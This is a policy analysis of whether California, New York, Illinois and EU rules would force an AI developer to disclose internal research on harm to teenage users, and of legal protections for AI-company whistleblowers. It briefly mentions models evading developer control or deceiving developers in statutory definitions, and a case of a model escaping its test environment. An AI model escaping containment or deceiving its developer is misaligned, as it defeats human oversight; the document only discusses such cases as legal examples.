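Lawsuits usually bring documents out years late, and only if someone can sue. California, New York and Illinois have tried to get some information out sooner by requiring frontier developers to publish safety information or send it to a state agency. None of the three states' laws would force a company to disclose research like Instagram's. European law comes closer, but mostly by giving a regulator grounds to ask for the study, and the public might never see it.

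A hypothetical case can show what each law would make a developer disclose, to whom, and when. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 teenagers who use its chatbot and finds that 12% feel worse about themselves after long conversations. If two million American teenagers use the chatbot and the sample is representative, that is 240,000 people. The company trains its own models, earns billions of dollars a year and has 60 million users in the European Union. Its researchers finish in March 2028, when the main duties in all these laws should be in force, and it releases its next model that June.

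### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the law's main disclosure section. The definitions are in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received just before the bill passed.

The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company in the example easily qualifies, but the maker of a companion app that runs on another company's model would not, regardless of how many teenagers used the app.

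The definition of catastrophic risk is where the survey drops out. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
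- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The survey concerns far more than 50 people, but feeling worse about oneself is probably not a serious injury, and the harm builds up over many separate conversations. An upsetting conversation also does not fit any item on the list. Even a study linking the chatbot to 60 suicides would not meet the definition, because each suicide would be a separate incident with one death. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in California, but the definition does not include it.

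When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can do this in a system card. Even if the definition of catastrophic risk covered teenagers' wellbeing, the developer would only have to publish its own summary, which could truthfully say that most teenagers reported neutral or positive experiences.

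The reports also come too early for this kind of research. A developer can test a model's knowledge of virology before release, but it can't survey the public about a model they haven't used. The March findings could appear in June at the earliest, in a report on a different model, and the company might argue that the findings didn't apply to that model.

SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty doesn't cover a teenager's use of a chatbot at home, because that isn't internal use. It does cover some of the records that outsiders are least able to reproduce, but the public can't see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests according to the official digest of the law in CalMatters' *SB 53*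 (2025). The committee's analysis shows that legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A survey result is none of these. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a chatbot that ignored its training and encouraged a suicide was out of its developer's control, but that would stretch the law's wording, and the company would then have to report the death, not the survey.

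Facebook's worst failure in 2021 was its evasive answer to senators. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk or how a large developer follows its own safety framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks. It also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company would not break SB 53 by telling a senator that it knew of no consensus on chatbots and teenagers' mental health, whatever was in its files. A state could still sue under ordinary consumer protection law, as New Mexico did over Meta's statements.

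When developers publish the required documents, they may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A reader can therefore tell that something is missing from a section on biological weapons. But a reader would not know that the survey was missing, because it was never part of a required document.

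### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three state laws, which all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They also define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and that definition excludes the survey.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The original version would have been no more likely to force out the Instagram research. According to an essay in Lawfare, it concerned disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

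The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't cover surveys like Instagram's, so the shorter deadline and larger fines would not have forced the company to disclose its research.

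The legislature did have internal research in mind. It notes in the act's opening findings that companies study the effects of their technologies and that access to information about "frontier AI capabilities" would improve public trust. The remark about company research seems to fit the Instagram studies, but they did not concern frontier AI capabilities, and findings explain a law without requiring anyone to do anything.

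Section 1429 is more promising because it allows the new office to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency" in keeping with the law's purpose. The office could try to use this power to make developers publish their research on harm to users, citing the legislature's own words about internal research. A developer would answer that every specific safety duty in the act concerns catastrophic risk, so a rule about teenagers' self-esteem would go beyond the act's purpose. The developer probably has the better argument. But of the three states, only New York gives its officials a plausible way to require publication of such research without a new statute.

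Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York had passed a similar requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

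An auditor might well come across the survey but would have no reason to report it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements on catastrophic risk, and hiding a study of unhappy teenagers doesn't violate any of them.

### The EU's AI Act

The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three state laws together are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The EU act uses similar mechanisms but defines harm much more broadly.

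The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risks include actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the harm from a chatbot that makes 12% of its teenage users feel worse could in principle count as a systemic risk.

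But a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The developer could therefore argue that this harm doesn't qualify, because much weaker chatbots also leave some teenagers feeling worse, as Instagram did without a chatbot. A regulator could reply that advanced models remember more about a user, flatter more convincingly and hold attention for longer. The survey didn't compare models, so it can't settle the argument.

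The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives public mental health as an example. A signatory therefore has to consider mental health, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and assess it no further.

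The survey fits the Code's category of harmful manipulation less well than the name suggests. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, by means such as persuasion or deception, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A teenager can feel worse after talking to a chatbot without being manipulated in this sense. A study showing that the chatbot made teenagers feel guilty about logging off would fit better. The Act separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age. The survey might be useful evidence in a case under that ban, but the ban doesn't require a company to disclose its research.

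If the developer did accept that its model posed a systemic risk to mental health, it would have to describe its assessment in a report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it released the model. It would also have to update the report if new evidence seriously undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. The survey could therefore reach the regulator before the June release. The public would see at most a summary, because signatories publish their reports only in summarised form and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

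The Act's rules on serious incidents are also broader than the American ones. They cover serious harm to a single person's health, and the Code includes mental health. If the developer traced a particular teenager's breakdown to its model, it might have to tell the AI Office within 15 days. But the survey gives only a percentage, with no individual case to report.

### Laws about chatbots and their users

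California's SB 243 also took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition probably includes general assistants that people treat as friends. The law applies whether or not the operator trained the model, so it covers companion apps that SB 53 does not.

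SB 243 deals mainly with suicide and self-harm. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots producing content that encourages either, and must publish the details. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish this information on its website.

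That report would not reveal the survey. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of how users are doing, because it depends on how many people use the chatbot and, like OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, on how well the software detects distress. Those estimates had serious gaps, but they gave the public more information than this law will require.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It doesn't require operators to report any results.

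Some legislators want to cover both catastrophes and harm to children in one law. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes this as a growing trend and objects to it, partly because it sees the child-safety rules as a way around an executive order by President Trump. One such bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, comes close to covering the survey. It would apply to chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users, if the provider's revenue is at least $25 million. Before or when adding a new model to the chatbot, the provider would have to publish summaries of all the child-safety assessments made under its protection plan, including their results. The bill would also forbid misleading omissions about risks to children, a ban that fits what Facebook did more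 closely than anything in the three enacted laws.

Even this bill would probably not cover the survey. Its definition of a child safety risk requires chatbot behaviour that would count as reckless or intentional in a human, and that causes bodily injury, death or "severe emotional distress". Feeling worse about oneself doesn't meet that standard. The definition also covers only chatbots that frontier developers operate with their own models, so a companion app using someone else's model might have to publish a plan for managing child safety risks even though none of its risks would fit the definition. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also sponsored the law that the governor signed, but that law contains none of the child safety duties.

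### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) fits the Instagram research better than any of the AI laws, and it already applies to Instagram. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and serious harm to a person's physical or mental wellbeing.

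A designated company doesn't have to publish its existing studies. It must publish a report on the results of its risk assessment, but can remove confidential information from the public version. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. The DSA's preamble says that assessments should use the best available information, so a company that had surveyed 10,000 teenagers would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored the results. The report comes out only after an independent audit. Platforms completed their first assessments in August 2023 and published the reports in November 2024.

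Whether the DSA applies to a chatbot depends on where people use it. If the chatbot is part of a designated platform, the platform has to include it in its risk assessment. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do that.

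A chatbot that searches the web may still count as a search engine. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold. But if the Commission designated only that feature, the company could argue that its duties applied only to web searches, which would exclude a long conversation about loneliness.

### The answers side by side

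For the survey of March 2028, the results are as follows.

| Law | Does it cover the company? | Does it cover this harm? | What must the company disclose? | Who receives it, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Nothing about the survey | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No, unless the new office makes a broader rule that survives in court | Nothing about the survey | Nobody |
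| Illinois | Yes | No | Nothing about the survey | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Perhaps, as a systemic risk to public health | Its own assessment, which should take account of the survey | The AI Office, at release or when the evidence changes; the public gets a summary at most |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a companion | Only suicide and self-harm | The number of crisis referrals, and its protocols | The Office of Suicide Prevention, every year from July 2027, which then publishes them |
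| EU Digital Services Act | Only if the Commission designates the chatbot, or it is part of a designated platform | Yes | A risk assessment, and the survey itself if the Commission asks | The Commission, yearly or on request; the public gets an edited report, possibly more than a year later |

A small companion app that uses another company's model could keep even more of its research private. SB 243 would probably be the only law in the table that applied to it, unless it had enough European users to fall under the DSA.

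Pending US proposals would not obviously change these answers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the safety framework required by a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws and also focuses on catastrophic risk. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, limits on AI that improves itself and a power to shut systems down in an emergency. None of the measures listed in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) is about research on users.

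### Why lawmakers chose narrow definitions

California's legislature first passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required independent audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of experts to propose an alternative. The legislature based SB 53 on their recommendations, then narrowed it further to reduce opposition. According to the committee's analysis, legislators dropped audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

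Newsom's veto of SB 1047 can't fully explain the choice of harms in SB 53. He objected to SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. The legislature might have responded with a law about how people use chatbots, but SB 53 still selects companies mainly by how much computing power they use.

The experts' advice offers a better explanation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen clearly adds danger. How much a chatbot adds to teenagers' poor self-image is less clear, because Instagram could make them feel bad about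 themselves long before they had chatbots. But a developer's own research may be the best evidence on that question, and the law lets the developer keep it private.

Supporters also make a practical case for narrow laws against mass-casualty disasters. The Lawfare essay argues that if these laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none at all. The record so far supports this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's survey of legislation up to June 2026, finds that the most ambitious state bills stalled while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that writing existing practice into law helps because it holds every major company to what the more careful ones already do. But companies already publish a good deal about weapons and hacking and very little about their users, and a law that copies current practice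 will copy that imbalance.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Because AI changes so fast, it argues, early rules may be useless and late ones may come after the damage. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and gives officials some means of checking. The report calls the law a first step and predicts that others will follow. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, also co-led the expert group that Newsom commissioned and has since joined Anthropic, which supported the bill. The report is therefore not a detached assessment, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The argument would apply just as well to chatbots and mental health, where the evidence is uncertain and the companies hold the best of it.

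Another advantage of a narrow definition is that companies can tell what it covers. A developer knows when it is testing a model's ability to help with nerve agents. "Harm to wellbeing" might include hundreds of small product experiments a year, and a company that had to disclose them all might run fewer, or leave out the awkward questions, as Meta's researchers say they had to. Lawmakers may also have thought it sensible to deal with children in separate laws such as SB 243, but those laws don't require companies to disclose what they learn about children.

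At the signing of the Illinois law, Didech compared it to the safeguards governments had built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison weakens the case for the narrow definition. Car safety rules exist mainly because of crashes that kill one or two people at a time, and would have saved very few lives if they had applied only to crashes with more than 50 casualties.

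The expert group argued for transparency by pointing to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The committee's analysis repeats this argument as a reason for SB 53's transparency reports. But smoking kills people separately, over decades, so if cigarettes were AI models, the tobacco companies' research would fail SB 53's single-incident test and the companies could lawfully have kept it secret.

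### One change to each law

California's legislature could require the transparency report to include a summary of any completed research on how the developer's products affect users' mental health. This would not change the definition of catastrophic risk, so the rules on incidents and safety frameworks would stay the same. The survey's main results would then become public with the June release.

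The same addition would achieve more in Illinois, because auditors there must check whether a developer has complied with the whole section that contains the transparency report. An independent auditor would have the right to see the survey and would have to check that the developer had reported it. New York's office could try to adopt a similar rule under section 1429, but the legislature could remove most of the legal doubt by naming user-harm research in that section.

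The EU could revise the Code so that signatories must always assess risks to mental health, as they already do for harmful manipulation. The survey would then very probably reach the AI Office, though not the public, and a developer could still dispute whether the harm was specific to advanced models. Under the DSA, the decisive step would be for the Commission to designate the whole chatbot, not just its search feature.

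SB 243 would need the smallest change. Under the current law, operators will have to send California a report every year, and the state will have to publish what they send. If the legislature required that report to include the findings of any research on users' mental health, the survey would be public by the summer of 2028. The rule would cover companion apps as well as the companies that train the largest models.

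## Can an employee lawfully reveal a troubling finding?

If no law forces a company to publish a study like that survey, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee. Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's studies, and federal law protected part of what she did because Facebook was a listed company and she told the SEC that it had misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC, and can reward them. Neither act gives similar protection to someone who hands documents to a newspaper, as Haugen also did.

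Employees of AI companies in the US are in a similar position. They can often tell a regulator that their company has broken the law, and since January 2026 some of them in California can also report a risk of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law. They have almost no legal protection if they go to a journalist.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and a disputed dismissal

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. A company can reasonably stop departing staff from taking its secrets to a rival, but a promise like this also covers opinions, so someone who signed it could break it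 by criticising OpenAI using only public information.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They accepted that companies needed to protect trade secrets, but asked them to let staff raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed.

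A month later, insiders objected that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer. That October, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The policy offers few specific guarantees and sends reports to OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company against them.

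In late 2025, when Anthropic was about to publish its policy, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs. An AI company that Transformer does not name sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a group that had been asking the company's employees about internal reporting channels. Karl Koch, who founded the group and co-wrote the article on Congress, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not agreed to do this. The figures would be useful but hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the channel.

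In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had also raised concerns about child safety, and Sayidali and colleagues say OpenAI dismissed her within weeks. OpenAI said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and that the decision was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the allegation.

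Outsiders can't tell who is right. The timing fits retaliation, but someone who criticises a product can also commit misconduct, and a complaint shouldn't make an employee impossible to dismiss. A court could look at how OpenAI had treated other staff accused of the same thing. California law would help the executive to some extent, because once an employee shows that a legally protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But her concerns about children would count as a protected report only if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking a law.

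### What California protects now

California has long forbidden employers in every industry to punish staff who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53 made this rule more useful at AI companies by giving those companies new legal duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now tell the state's attorney general, for example, that a large developer has made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, ignored its own safety framework or failed to report a critical safety incident.

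SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law, provided the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether the term covers only the safety team or also everyone who guards the company's models against theft.

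Covered employees can report such a danger to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. An employee who went to a Senate committee, as Haugen did, might therefore have no protection under the act.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly ones to the board. But an employee can use the channel in good faith and still lack the "reasonable cause" that the act requires for protection from retaliation. If the company then identified the employee, which the act doesn't explicitly forbid, that employee would have no claim under SB 53.

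*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text does not protect outside evaluators or contractors, though AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It also lists the people whom covered employees may tell, and the list does not include private nonprofits like METR. One of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

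Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It cites the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and still killed people. An engineer who feared the consequences of a lawful military use of a model could not rely on this part of the law.

The law applies only to frontier developers, but staff at smaller companies in California still have the older protection for reporting lawbreaking. That protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* is therefore partly mistaken when it complains that the law's narrow scope leaves most people who work at AI companies unprotected.

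The maximum state penalty for retaliation is also small, at $10,000 per violation. A developer counts as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a company with that revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, which is a more serious deterrent. For someone with as much equity at stake as Kokotajlo, the damages could be hundreds of times the penalty.

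The law addresses agreements like those OpenAI's insiders complained about. Companies may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents protected disclosures, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Bloomberg Government reads this as a ban on agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no explicit protection for public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The institute's reading fits the act better, because the act's list of who may receive a report does not include journalists.

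A protected report may also achieve very little, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of the law.

### New York and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. The danger can be to a single person. Most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking.

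A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting AI companies to its AI Office. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if they told the authorities and nothing happened, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report to the AI Office, but EU law would probably be little help if the company then dismissed the engineer.

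### The bills in Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who warn of a danger that isn't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who work on AI if they reported a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether to federal officials or inside the company. According to Grassley's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the bill also covers former employees, and people who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages.

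Companies could not use agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Arbitration can keep a dispute out of public view and also silence someone. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current law with the Hugging Face break-in. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The employee might well have expected harm far below SB 53's threshold. Grassley's bill would have required only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. Courts have applied that test to federal employees for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious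 it would be.

The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 20 August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

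The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, includes its own whistleblower protections. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), the draft would also override some state AI laws. In July they introduced one part of it as a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Their summary of the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), covers audits, incident reports and risk frameworks but does not mention whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

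In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups warned against trading state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection. They argued that employees would have fewer violations to report if Congress overrode the state laws. That is a good argument against abolishing the state rules outright, but it has less force against the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would replace them with similar federal duties on catastrophic risk. The Act would also leave general state laws in place, probably including California's older whistleblower law.

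### Three employees with something to report

Suppose three people work in California for a large frontier developer that is not publicly traded, and all three have signed ordinary confidentiality agreements.

A biologist on the safety team finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Managers plan to release it without the filters that the company promised in its published safety framework. A user researcher finds in a survey that 12% of teenagers felt worse about themselves, and the company shelves the results. An economist finds that firms using the company's AI hired 8% fewer junior staff than similar firms, and managers refuse to release the study.

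The table shows whether the law would protect each of them for telling a regulator.

| Finding | California law now | New York law, if they worked there | Grassley's bill, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teenagers' mental health | Only if the study points to lawbreaking | Perhaps, as a danger to public health | Perhaps, as a danger to public health |
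| Job losses | Only if the study points to lawbreaking | Only if the study points to lawbreaking | Only if the study points to a violation of federal law |

The biologist is in the best position because, as a covered employee, they can report the danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, or use the anonymous internal channel. The planned release would also breach the company's framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, so any other employee who knew of the plan could report it as a violation. But a contractor who found the same result while red-teaming the model would have no protection in California, unless a court decided that the contractor was really an employee.

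The biologist would also have less to report if the likely harm were smaller. A pathogen that could plausibly kill 30 people but not more than 50 would fall below SB 53's threshold, leaving only the company's breach of its framework to report. If the company had also never promised the filters, the biologist might have nothing to report.

The user researcher's legal protection depends on what the company has said. If the company has told parents that it knows of no evidence that its chatbot upsets teenagers, the researcher could reasonably believe that it is deceiving consumers, and California law would protect a report to the attorney general or the FTC. New Mexico won its case against Meta on a similar theory. If the company has said nothing, the researcher probably has no violation to report.

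Grassley's bill might not help either. The harm reported in the survey is already happening to many teenagers, which helps the researcher's case, but feeling worse about oneself is mild compared with most dangers to public health. Disclosing a study that linked the chatbot to suicide attempts would have a much better chance of protection. In Europe, a researcher could tell the AI Office if the company had left the survey out of a risk assessment that should have included it.

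The economist has almost no protected way to raise the finding, because refusing to publish research is lawful and fewer junior jobs are not a danger to health, safety or national security. The economist can complain to a manager but can be fired for it, since most American employees have no general protection against dismissal. Yet publishing the study would probably do the least harm of the three, because it contains nothing that would help an attacker and needn't identify anyone.

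If any of them called a journalist instead, none of the American laws or bills in the table would clearly protect them. The company could fire and sue them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. The OpenAI employee who in November 2026 gave the *New York Times* a document about ChatGPT's relationship advice appears to have taken this risk, judging from reports of the document's contents.

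The biologist would have the best reason to go public if regulators ignored the warning, but also the most dangerous material to hand over. The biologist could leave out the pathogen and tell a journalist only that the company was about to break its promise. That would make the disclosure much safer for the public, but not lawful under the confidentiality agreement.

The economist could resign and speak in general terms about how the company treats research, as Tom Cunningham did to his colleagues when he left OpenAI. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would still cover the unpublished figures, but it would not normally forbid the economist from giving an opinion. A non-disparagement agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo would forbid critical opinions.

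### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's employees recently gained some of the protection that Haugen had. The company sold shares in its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading has begun. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore protects Anthropic's staff if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. It explicitly covers reports to members of Congress, which SB 53 may not. The Supreme Court has held that it also covers people who work for a listed company's contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

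Employees of a private company can go to the SEC, because deceiving its investors is illegal too. They have more to report once the company is listed, because it then has to make regular public statements about its business and risks, and an internal finding can show that one of those statements is misleading. The company can be liable for a serious omission from its prospectus even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

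This would help the user researcher most. If a listed developer told investors it had no sign of harm to young users, the survey would contradict that claim. Investors would have reason to care, as Meta's settlement with the states showed. The economist's study of junior jobs would probably still not qualify, because it doesn't contradict anything the company is likely to tell shareholders. But it would be a matter for the SEC if the economist had found that the AI saved customers 10 minutes a day while the company was telling investors it saved 50.

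An employee who reports a worrying result is protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has deceived investors or broken the SEC's rules, and a small study may be too minor to affect the share price. In 2011, in a case against Boeing, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees of listed companies who leak to the media.

Anthropic's unusual structure could affect what happens to internal reports. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, so the quarterly summaries of staff concerns that SB 53 requires should reach directors whom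 shareholders did not choose. This might make the board more willing to act, but it gives employees no additional right to tell anyone outside the company.

Google and Meta have been listed for years. Staff at xAI, which ArcaMax describes as part of SpaceX, have worked for a listed company since SpaceX went public in June 2026. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), OpenAI said that month that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but that a listing might "be a while". OpenAI's employees can already report securities fraud to the SEC, but they lack most of what Sarbanes-Oxley would add if the company were listed.

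### Employers' reasons for confidentiality

Executives fear that broad protection would let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The fear is reasonable at companies where a short description of a training method could be worth a great deal to a rival. A 2016 federal law addresses part of the problem by letting an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The company loses much less this way than it would if a newspaper printed the secret. The law doesn't cover reports of dangers that don't break any law.

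User privacy is a stronger argument against leaks at an AI company than it was at Facebook. Most of the Instagram slides contained survey percentages, whereas an AI company's evidence may include a suicidal teenager's messages. An employee who copied those messages for a journalist could badly hurt the teenager, who might be identifiable even with the name removed. The employee could usually make the same point with aggregate figures.

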